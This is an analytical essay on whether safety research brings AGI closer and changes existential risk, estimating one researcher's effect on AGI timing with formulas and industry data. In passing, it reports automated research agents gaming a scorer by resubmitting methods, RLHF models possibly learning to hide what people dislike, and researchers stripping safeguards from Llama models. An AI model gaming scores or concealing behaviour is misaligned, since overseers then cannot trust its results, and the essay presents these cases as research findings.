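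How much safety research reduces the danger depends on the problem. If safety comes in degrees, every improvement makes a release less dangerous. If it is all or nothing, a half-solved problem may leave a catastrophe about as likely as before. And if alignment is very hard, one more researcher hardly changes the chance of solving it in time, but her partial results can still reassure a company. The argument that such reassurance makes safety research harmful is strongest when safety is all or nothing, alignment is very hard and the people in charge do not realise it. If alignment is within reach and the outcome could go either way, the same research may prevent the catastrophe.

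Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure enough that they would go ahead anyway. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones, and Dai thinks it may do more harm than good. He would rather people made illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. His advice implies that once a researcher has convinced everyone that a problem is serious, she should perhaps leave it and look for another that nobody has noticed.

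As Dai recognises, Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF suggest that researchers may have to solve a visible problem first to learn how to solve a hidden one. A commenter on Dai's post worried less about lost time than about methods that make the hidden problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. A model that has learned to give answers people like may also have learned to hide what they would dislike.

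Another commenter challenged the first premise, which he called the halt assumption. He wrote that alignment problems are plainly unsolved and nobody in power is moving to stop. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Someone else expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if researchers had shown that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. If they are right, both the premise and Dai's conclusion fail, because repairing a system that companies would release anyway makes it safer without speeding up its release.

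Competition supports one premise and undermines another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a developer that values safety may still deploy early and evaluate less because it expects rivals to do the same. Such a developer accepts more risk, as the third premise requires. But if competition is fierce enough, the developer won't hold back any release, so safety research can't bring one forward.

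Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and who picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. If research lets safety measures preserve more usefulness, this developer can get more safety for the same total sacrifice. According to the post, developers do not necessarily choose this way.

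### When developers take back the safety they gain

People sometimes respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, cites a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Later studies of NASCAR racing found especially strong evidence of the effect.

A small model with invented numbers shows how this could happen with AI. A lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, after researchers have achieved a level of safety S. Humanity survives with probability 1 − C/S. The lab values life without AI at 10, life with AI at 10 + C and a catastrophe at zero, so it chooses C to maximise

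(1 − C/S) × (10 + C)

When S is 20, the lab's best choice is C = 5, and the chance of survival is 75%. When S doubles to 40, the best choice rises to C = 15, and the chance of survival falls to 62.5%. The extra safety makes a catastrophe more likely because the lab uses it to deploy a much more powerful system. If the lab considered life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, the chance of survival would stay at 50% regardless of the amount of safety work. Trammell describes one model in which the lab fully offsets the safety work and another in which the work backfires.

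Now suppose nobody yet knows how to build a system more capable than C = 5. The lab deploys a C = 5 system whether S is 20 or 40, and doubling the safety level raises survival from 75% to 87.5%. So the effect depends on whether fear of an accident is holding the lab back. In 2024 Trammell guessed that it mostly was not, which would make risk compensation weak. He expected that to change if developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks.

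Critics answer that engineers in other fields have reduced risk without worrying much that people would respond by taking more risks. The designers of seat belts did not first have to prove that drivers wouldn't speed up. This is a fair reason to expect riskier behavior to offset only part of the benefit of safety work. But drivers who speed up bear much of the extra danger themselves, while a lab that speeds up imposes most of it on others.

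### The argument that safety makes the final failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety measures may increase existential risk even if they work as intended. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would improve her grip, so she would fall from higher up, and a bystander who cares about her should refuse to hand it over. For AI, their argument has four premises:

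1. A safety failure will happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three kinds. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators accept that a failure will come but hope to limit the damage. Holists think the first failure is the wrong thing to focus on, because people may learn from it or because AI's benefits may outweigh the harm.

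The philosophers answer all three in much the same way. They argue that safety measures depend on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety needs very fine control, while causing damage does not. Even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the results will be worse the later this happens. They allow that measures that both help prevent a failure and reduce its harm could be worthwhile, like handles fixed to the cliff that the climber can grab as she falls.

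An example from Cappelen and colleagues shows a weakness in their second premise. A terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it means the first successful attack is the much larger one on the town, but it still saves 2,000 people. Preventing smaller AI disasters would also save lives if those disasters would not have prevented larger ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a smaller disaster might prompt people to take precautions, and that a reputation for safety could attract funding and bring the final catastrophe nearer. Both are possible, but the argument needs evidence that people would react in these ways.

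Cappelen and colleagues published their argument in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that developers were rushing ahead without any promising alignment method, so a lack of safety progress may not stop them. Another noted that the safety measure Yudkowsky argues for is a halt to development.

We can't estimate the invented researcher's indirect effect from these arguments, but we can calculate how small a harmful effect would cancel her contribution. Her direct effect of 16 microdooms is about 0.0064% of a total AI risk of 25%. If her work also raised the probability of a dangerous release by 0.0064% of its current value, or about one part in 16,000, the benefit would disappear. Nobody could observe a change that small, so she can only ask whether her research would reassure a company about a system that is still dangerous.

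### Critch's argument about who uses the research

AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because whether it helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it. If someone wants to build an unsafe AGI, an obedient AI will help them and a truthful AI will answer their questions truthfully. Interpretability tools help developers understand their models and so build the next ones faster. Critch concludes that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring AGI nearer, since companies quickly use them to improve their products and programming tools.

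He does not think that this always makes the world less safe. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it gave the public a chance to start understanding and dealing with AI, and he accepts that an earlier AGI could be safer if it avoided an overhang of computing power. He objects to researchers assuming that work will have good results because it is labeled "safety". He thinks they have to work out how particular companies and governments will use their findings, and he knows of no shortcut for doing so.

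One objection is that Critch has stretched the meaning of alignment. If an AI does what its user wants and the user destroys the world, the alignment worked and something else went wrong. Someone who thinks an uncontrollable AI is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than an obedient one in the wrong hands can still expect research on obedience to help, even if it speeds AI up. This doesn't refute Critch, though, because it replaces a general assurance with the kind of estimate Critch asks for, of who will control the technology. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* treats misuse as a separate "bad principal problem", in which better alignment does harm if the person whose wishes the AI follows has bad intentions.

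Another objection is that without the safety community, companies would still want AI that does as users ask, so they would pay for similar advances themselves, perhaps with methods that worked less well on more powerful systems. AI would then be equally capable but less safe. The strength of this objection again depends on additionality, so it is much stronger for research that companies urgently need than for theoretical research that they would not fund.

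### Founders, ideas and evaluations

Safety-minded people may have affected the pace of AI most through the companies they helped to start. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, was already worried about the dangers of AGI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. Dario Amodei, who had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety problems, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AGI, had done more than anyone to accelerate it. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind to find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

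Altman was well placed to know why he and his colleagues started OpenAI, but not what would have happened otherwise. Much of the underlying technology came from people with no particular interest in safety. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Christiano reports that Alec Radford's early work at OpenAI on training transformers to predict text had nothing to do with alignment.

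Christiano thinks that safety-minded people sped up AI, mainly by recognizing sooner than others that heavy spending on larger models was worthwhile. His chief example is OpenAI's training of GPT-3. He distinguishes this from accidental side effects of safety research, because the people involved were deliberately trying to make AI more capable. This distinction matters less for estimating a newcomer's effect on AGI timing than for assigning blame. If joining the safety field makes her more likely to take a job building frontier models, the estimate should include that possibility, whatever her motives.

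In a later forum debate, one participant argued that this influence is largely over. When Yudkowsky was writing about AGI in 2008, few people took it seriously, so each new convert could make a big difference. Now the idea is widespread, and persuading one more person to care about it adds little. His opponent replied that the safety community's share of capabilities progress over the past decade looks very large if we count the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. He also doubted that wide discussion had made safety-minded people less influential. He thought most researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become respectable, while those who think independently about what comes next still set the direction. He also thought Anthropic caught up with its older rivals partly because it had staff who took self-improving AI seriously.

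The same critic thought that METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, was contributing more to acceleration than people realised. He did not explain how in that exchange, but some possible ways are obvious. A good test gives developers a target, and a chart of rapid progress may attract investors as well as worried regulators. Showing that METR had sped AI up would require finding companies that changed their plans because of its results and would not have learned the same thing from their own tests. Large developers test their models constantly, so they probably learn less from an outside evaluation than investors and the public do.

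Both sides agree that the early founders mattered, but they disagree about whether someone joining today resembles them. The hypothetical researcher is one of 1,100 people in an established field and has no plans to start a company, so the history of DeepMind or OpenAI is a poor guide to her average effect. That history does suggest that a few unusual careers account for most of the acceleration, much as a few researchers may account for most of the safety benefit.

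### Ways of slowing AI down

Delay is harder to document than acceleration because a product that was never released has no launch date. The clearest evidence concerns the use of AI, not its development. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* observes that organisations making decisions about crime, insurance or child welfare mostly use statistical methods that are decades old. Safety is a major reason, since complex models can fail in conditions that their developers did not test. A hospital sepsis-prediction tool made by the software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but did much worse in practice. Researchers who expose such failures can make customers more cautious, which may reduce the money available for new models but does not stop a developer from building them.

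Safety researchers can influence AI developers through regulation. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and Yoshua Bengio and other safety researchers helped write it. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their most advanced models for severe risks and to go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable. An evaluation that finds a serious danger could therefore delay a release. But the companies have a large say in what counts as acceptable, so the code may formalise the threshold that worries Dai and Krueger without lowering it.

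Warnings can work even without a law. Some researchers have shown how easily they could remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama models, and people who want stronger rules often cite the demonstration. One critic who shares many of Critch's doubts still considers such work very positive. Another commenter added that it helps only because the results are public. A company that kept them private could use the same knowledge to bypass the safeguards.

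In a debate with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano predicted that warnings would produce a total delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical scenario that ends badly. Alfour was less hopeful that anyone could turn extra time and money into useful safety research. These are forecasts about society as a whole, so one researcher could claim only a small share of the delay. The Pentagon's contract with xAI after the Grok incident also shows that a company can have an embarrassing public failure without losing its customers.

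Developers sometimes delay their own releases. Christiano writes that Anthropic had trained a chatbot much like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT came out, and deliberately used it for research without publicising it, although a demonstration would have helped to raise money. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years, one that anyone could download and modify, because the company wanted more time for safety tests. OpenAI released it in early August, so the tests delayed one product by a few weeks, and there is no sign that they slowed OpenAI's other research.

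A safety researcher can withhold results that would help developers. Some people doubt that this achieves much, because staff can take what they know to another company. One critic thought real secrecy would need legal penalties like those that protect military projects. Secrecy also slows down safety research. A defender of publishing pointed out that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one, so even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, AI progress would speed up by less than 10%, whereas ending publication might halve the pace of safety research. This comparison is rough because the two groups may not be equally skilled and a few rare discoveries matter far more than the rest. It supports withholding particular results rather than keeping everything secret.

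Christiano objects to a broader strategy of delay, in which safety researchers avoid anything that would make AI more useful. He compares it to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. He argues that refusing to work on RLHF would have hidden what models could already do and made later progress more abrupt. People who want a delay can pursue it more directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has moved from funding technical research to advocacy because its leaders doubted that the research would produce results in time.

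A researcher's choice of employer can also speed up or slow down AI. Dai developed his argument after feeling uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic in 2025 to work on alignment. Carlsmith might help the company release its models sooner. But a commenter suggested he could explain neglected problems to the people building the models, and Dai hoped he would. Another critic would have preferred Carlsmith to campaign for an international treaty on AGI.

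Finally, safety research can delay AGI by drawing in people who would otherwise have worked on capabilities, but only to the extent that AI companies can't find equally good replacements. The hypothetical researcher would otherwise have worked on pandemic prevention, so AI developers lose nothing when she joins the safety field. A colleague who turned down a job at an AI company to join her might slow progress toward AGI slightly until the company filled the job.

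## How far can one researcher move the date of AGI?

To quantify these influences, we need to convert a piece of AI progress into a change in the date of AGI. Rohin Shah, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that such progress brings AGI forward by the time the rest of the field would have needed to achieve it.

Shah was replying to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which argued that a slight improvement today could bring a lethal AGI much closer because progress compounds.

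To see why Shah disagreed, let C stand for AI capability and suppose that it grows in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC

Here k is the growth rate. If someone raises C by a fraction x, the rest of the field would have reached the same level after a time of

Δt = ln(1 + x) / k

If capability doubles every year, k is ln 2, and a 1% gain puts the field 5.2 days ahead. After ten years, the gap between capability with and without the gain is 1,024 times wider, but capability is also growing 1,024 times faster, so the lead is still 5.2 days. AGI therefore comes 5.2 days early, whether it was one year away or ten. Another commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* called exponentials "memoryless" for this reason.

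Conjecture illustrated its argument with a graph in which a "small increase" brought the lethal system much closer. Shah pointed out that this increase equaled the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the remaining time. He thought someone might have to get GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing power to have that effect.

Conjecture answered that a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment today, growing at 20% a year, is worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. The extra investment would grow to $12.4 billion, but if the field was already investing $100 billion and that also grew by 20% a year, the extra money would remain 2% of the total. Investment would run about 40 days ahead of its old path throughout. Shah also asked why Conjecture was measuring progress in dollars, and why the discovery would be worth the same amount if someone made it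 later.

### When an early push counts for more or less

One commenter accepted Shah's point about exponentials but wondered whether the compounding argument might work if growth were hyperbolic, so that each doubling took less time than the one before. It would partly work, because early gains would then matter more than late ones of the same proportion. Suppose capability takes four years to double now and will take only one year later. A 1% gain is worth 21 days now and 5 days later, so people should worry more about the early gain. But the 21-day lead still doesn't grow. As long as the pace of progress depends only on how far the field has got, the field reaches each later level of capability 21 days early.

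The lead can shrink if some of the effort behind AI grows on its own schedule. Let I(t) be that effort and f(C) the influence of existing capability on the pace of progress:

dC/dt = I(t) × f(C)

change in the date of AGI = lead today × I(today) / I(when AGI arrives)

If outside effort doubles before AGI arrives, a one-hour lead shrinks to half an hour, because the larger field would have needed only half an hour to do the same work. In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano similarly guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would plausibly bring AGI only half a year closer, since raising money, making chips, training people and building products still take time.

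There is a little evidence against this shrinkage. A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group, reported that in its data on AI and other technologies, large advances didn't seem to affect the later rate of progress. But the work was unpublished, the dataset was small, and nobody had done rigorous statistics on it.

A lead can also grow if a discovery attracts more investment than the field would have attracted anyway at the same level of capability. This is the best case for Conjecture's argument. If investors respond only to how capable AI is, a one-hour lead only brings their money forward by an hour. But a discovery that makes AI famous may attract money that equally capable but obscure systems would not have. If the extra money speeds up progress by 0.01% for ten years, it adds almost nine hours to the original lead. Habryka's side of the RLHF dispute depends on this kind of effect.

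The rule is hard to apply to real discoveries such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture wrote that players of the text game AI Dungeon had known the trick for a few years before it spread, and that this gap had drastically slowed progress. Christiano doubted that the game was the source. He thought people inside AI companies had discussed the idea many times, and that it caught on when models became good enough to use it. On his account, the delay had almost no effect on the date of AGI, except perhaps through investment. Conjecture replied that the technique made models more impressive and so brought in attention and money earlier. They disagreed mainly about how soon others would have used the idea and how investors reacted, and less about the mathematics of growth.

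Conjecture also argued that GPT-2 and GPT-3 turned researchers towards very large language models, and that AI might otherwise have developed in a different and safer direction. If that is right, asking how long the field would have taken to make the same advances misses the most important effect, because it might never have made them. This could matter a great deal for the people who built GPT-3, but it matters less for someone who joins a field that has already settled on an approach.

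In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding people and computing power. In their model, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable models are, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and the engineers probably overestimated the gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution to its own progress is growing but is not yet large enough to sustain the acceleration. Progress therefore still relies on growing budgets, and an early lead shrinks to the extent that those budgets would grow anyway.

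### From a share of the work to minutes

Shah's rule gives a formula for one person's effect:

**years moved = s × λ × B × y / N**

- s is the share of AI progress that comes from research, as opposed to more computing power and other causes
- λ is a discount for people working in parallel, who sometimes duplicate each other's work. At 0.5, 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more research progress
- B is her contribution to capabilities relative to that of a full-time capabilities researcher
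- y is the number of years she works
- N is the number of capabilities researchers

The term B × y / N is the fraction of a year's capabilities research that she supplies, and s and λ convert that fraction into overall progress. The formula assumes that her lead stays the same until AGI.

The invented researcher works for five years. With s at 0.3, λ at 0.5, B at 0.1 and N at 10,000, she moves the date of AGI by

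0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.0000075 years

or about four minutes.

The values of s and B follow Christiano's 2023 guesses. He thought that capabilities research accounted for less than 30% of progress toward AGI, with the rest coming from better computers, experience with products, people gaining skills and so on. He also guessed that safety researchers who ignore the side effects of their projects advance capabilities about 10% as much as they would by working on them directly. His impression was that others in the safety community would say 100%, or 1,000% for good alignment work. If B is 10, the invented researcher brings AGI about six and a half hours closer.

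A B of 10 can't be typical, because if all 1,100 people in the safety field contributed that much, they would do the work of 11,000 capabilities researchers, more than the 10,000 in the example. A few people whose ideas spread widely could still have a B that high. Conjecture warned that small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher dismissed their own. On these assumptions, with B at 0.1, the whole field working for five years would bring AGI about three days closer.

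For an exceptional researcher, it is easier to estimate their share of the field's output directly. Someone who supplies 1% of all capabilities research for a year does the work of 100 ordinary researchers and moves the date by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 years, or about 13 hours. If nobody else was pursuing the same ideas, the 0.5 discount for parallel work may not apply, which would double the estimate to 26 hours.

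The formula also works for delays. Suppose a colleague turns down a capabilities job to work on safety, and the AI company takes six months to find an equally good replacement. The field loses half a year of one researcher's work, which postpones AGI by 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 / 10,000 years, or about four minutes. This delay would cancel the hypothetical researcher's acceleration.

### Turning extra investment into time

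If a safety discovery attracts a one-off sum X of extra investment, and the industry would have invested I that year anyway, then

years moved = λ × X / I

The formula leaves out s because money can buy computing power as well as research. It uses λ again on the assumption that extra money, like extra people, achieves less than average. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment, against a total of $200 to $500 billion. With λ at 0.5, these estimates imply that ChatGPT brought AGI four to nine days closer.

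Budgets have grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Suppose the invented researcher's method for detecting deception leads a developer to invest an extra $10 million. That would bring AGI 53 minutes closer if OpenAI's computing budget were the industry's entire investment, or about five minutes closer if the industry invests ten times that amount. So an extra $10 million would move the date slightly more than the direct contribution of her research to capabilities over five years. A researcher who worries about her effect on timing should think about who will pay for products based on her work, as well as who will read her papers.

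Some discoveries raise spending permanently instead of adding a single sum. In that case we can ask how long spending would have taken to reach the higher level by itself:

years moved = ln(1 + X / I) / g

where g is the growth rate of spending. A budget that triples every year has a g of ln 3, so it reaches a level 1% higher in 3.3 days. If it grew by only 20% a year, the same 1% would be worth 20 days. Extra money buys less time when spending is already growing quickly.

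### How much progress depends on researchers

The product s × λ is the percentage by which progress speeds up if the number of researchers rises by 1%. Economists call this an elasticity. The example's values give 0.15, and recent estimates suggest both higher and lower values.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled AI output as a combination of computing power and labour. They inferred the importance of each from how US research organisations divide their income, on the principle that firms pay for each input in proportion to its contribution. About 80% went on payroll, which implies an elasticity of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing. Using 0.8 in place of s × λ increases the invented researcher's estimated effect on the date of AGI from four minutes to 21.

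In this model, computing power still drives most of the growth. It doubled about every two years, which at an elasticity of 0.2 is enough to double output every ten years, the rate at which AI papers and patents grew. The number of researchers rose much more slowly. But someone deciding whether to join would be adding a researcher, so the relevant figure for her is the elasticity of output with respect to researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk used payroll data for research organisations in general, however, and leading AI companies spend far more of their money on chips.

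Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing allows a rough check on labour's share of research costs. The company spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that it spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use. Labour was therefore at most 35% of the combined total, and its share of research costs was lower because the personnel figure includes non-research staff such as salespeople and lawyers. An older estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model.

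We also have to allow for the progress that comes from training larger models. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, while the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold. On those figures, algorithms account for about 42% of the combined growth. Multiplying that share by labour's 35% gives an s of about 0.15, half the value in the example, and reduces the hypothetical researcher's effect to two minutes. A newer estimate puts algorithmic gains at tenfold a year, which would raise algorithms' share to 60% and s to about 0.21.

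Labour's share is probably falling. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, while staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Pay per employee would have to rise quickly to keep labour's share from falling.

An extra researcher may also achieve little without extra computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily AI companies can substitute one for the other, based on how companies' spending on each changed as wages and computing costs changed. When they measured computing power directly, the two seemed easy to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But researchers may need to run experiments at nearly the scale of the best models, and those experiments become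 more expensive as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many such experiments a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

If the second result is right, and computing power is what companies lack, an extra researcher mostly takes experiments away from her colleagues and hardly moves the date. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs, so companies need many experiments, but we can't infer from this how much a researcher could do with fewer. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on whether researchers can substitute for computing power inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress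 they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

Some new algorithms are also useful only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this idea, in which capability stops rising once algorithms get ahead of the available computing power. A safety researcher who discovered a better algorithm at that point wouldn't affect the date of AGI until computing power caught up, and by then someone else might have found the same algorithm.

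Nobody seems to have measured λ by itself for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues define it in their model but estimate only its combination with the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. They find that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which fits a λ of 0.5 or, if ideas get harder to find twice as fast, a λ of 1. The 0.5 in the example is therefore a guess, but a higher λ could at most double the result unless researchers make each other more productive.

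### How many people work on capabilities

The figure of 10,000 capabilities researchers is also approximate. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. OpenAI had 4,500 in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Mint's *AI boom?*. Many of these people work in sales, support or administration, and some work on safety, but the totals leave out Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies and all the universities.

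Headcounts from different companies are also hard to combine. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that its count for OpenAI includes many support staff, while the figures for Google's AI division may leave out similar staff. One could easily defend an N of 5,000 or 50,000, depending on who counts as a capabilities researcher and whether most university research brings AGI any closer.

The table shows how far the invented researcher's effect changes when one assumption changes and the others stay at their starting values.

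| Assumption | Change in the date of AGI |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 4 minutes |
| Elasticity of 0.8 for labour, from Douglas and Verstyuk | 21 minutes |
| s of 0.15, from Anthropic's costs and algorithms' share of progress | 2 minutes |
| N of 5,000 | 8 minutes |
| N of 50,000 | 47 seconds |
| N of 10,000 in her first year, doubling every year | 1.5 minutes |
| B of 1 | 39 minutes |
| B of 10 | 6.6 hours |

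B is the input that matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Researchers could learn more about it by tracing which safety papers capabilities teams use and asking those teams how long they would have taken to find the same results.

### When AI systems do the research

Counting people was a reasonable way to estimate N when people did all the research, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Research has not sped up 45-fold, since much of it is deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish. Even the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported is probably an overestimate.

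Suppose AI makes every capabilities researcher four times as productive. N then rises to the equivalent of 40,000 unassisted researchers, and the invented researcher's effect falls from four minutes to one. But if she uses the same tools and also becomes four times as productive, her effect returns to four minutes. AI assistance changes her share only if it helps her work more or less than it helps theirs.

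*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents, built at Anthropic using its model Claude Opus 4.8, that do alignment research by themselves. Each group of five agents worked on one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, in a small AI model. The agents read the literature, chose a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate system for scoring. They shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

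For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150, about 37 times as much.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts, and some of its lead may be due to luck. Existing tests could also score solutions to these problems automatically. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of attempts in which they caught agents cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. They caution that the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to judge.

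These agents did safety research, but a company can use similar agents for capabilities research, where results are often easier to score automatically. If agents did as much capabilities work as 100,000 people, N would be 110,000 and the invented researcher's effect would fall to about 21 seconds. Anthropic appears to want something like this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI.

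She could also run agents. At $4 an hour, one agent working around the clock costs about $35,000 a year, not counting the chips it uses to train other models. If she directs 50 of them, B has to include whatever their methods contribute to capabilities, and B may depend more on her computing budget than on her own ability. Additionality also becomes harder to judge, since a colleague might have given the same agents the same task.

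Human researchers could matter more than these estimates imply if AI can't do every part of the job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so a surplus of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. As AI becomes more capable, the share of tasks that need people shrinks. Until that share reaches zero, AI labour becomes abundant on the tasks it can do, and progress depends increasingly on the people who do the rest.

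We don't know which tasks those will be. A common suggestion is research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this. They started 30 runs from ideas written by human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. This suggests that agents don't need human direction on problems with a clear score, though they may need it on problems where nobody yet knows how to measure success.

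If progress came to depend on the judgment of 500 people, N would be 500 rather than 10,000 or 110,000. With the other inputs unchanged, the invented researcher would move the date by about 80 minutes, but only if her safety work helped with those 500 people's decisions.

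## What does an earlier or later AGI do to risk?

A change in the date of AGI affects existential risk only if the world would be safer on one date than on the other. For a small change, the timing cost in the accounting formula is a product:

**timing cost = years by which AGI comes sooner × risk added by each year of acceleration**

The hypothetical researcher brings AGI forward by about 0.0000075 years. To convert that into microdooms, we need to know how people would have used that time and what harm the wait would have done.

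Extra time gives safety researchers longer to work, and we can roughly estimate the benefit from the assumptions behind the researcher's direct effect. If the field keeps growing by 21% a year, its cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate, so one more year adds 0.275 of a doubling. If each doubling removes 5% of a 25% risk, the extra year removes 0.34 percentage points of risk, or about 3,400 microdooms.

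People outside safety research would also use the extra time. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) expects that governments and companies would be better prepared after more years of using AI, and that progress in other sciences would help. In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano guessed that bringing AI forward by a month does about ten times as much harm as a month of extra safety research does good. The multiple depends on how much other useful preparation is going on, and he expected it to rise as the world began to adapt. Multiplying the 0.34 points by ten makes a year worth 3.4 points.

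Delaying AGI also has downsides. Until someone builds a well-behaved superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), people remain exposed to wars and engineered pandemics that it might prevent, and keep dying of diseases that it might cure. Forethought adds that the last years before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, because weaker AI systems may help people make biological weapons and great powers may be tempted to fight. A later AGI might also be built in a way that makes it harder to teach human values. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make this easier than it would be with a system trained from scratch to win games.

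### McAleese's model of delay

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese weighs the benefits of delaying superintelligence against the costs. He expects superintelligence to follow AGI, so applying his comparison to AGI here assumes that moving one date moves the other by the same amount.

McAleese borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and does not grow while people wait for that event.

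McAleese's main input is the step risk from AI. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thinks the figure could have been 90% or more without any alignment work, and that it had to be well above 10%, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the whole century. Ord's estimate already allows for a great deal of future safety work. McAleese then assumes that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take 50 years to solve and the risk in 2026 would be about 46%.

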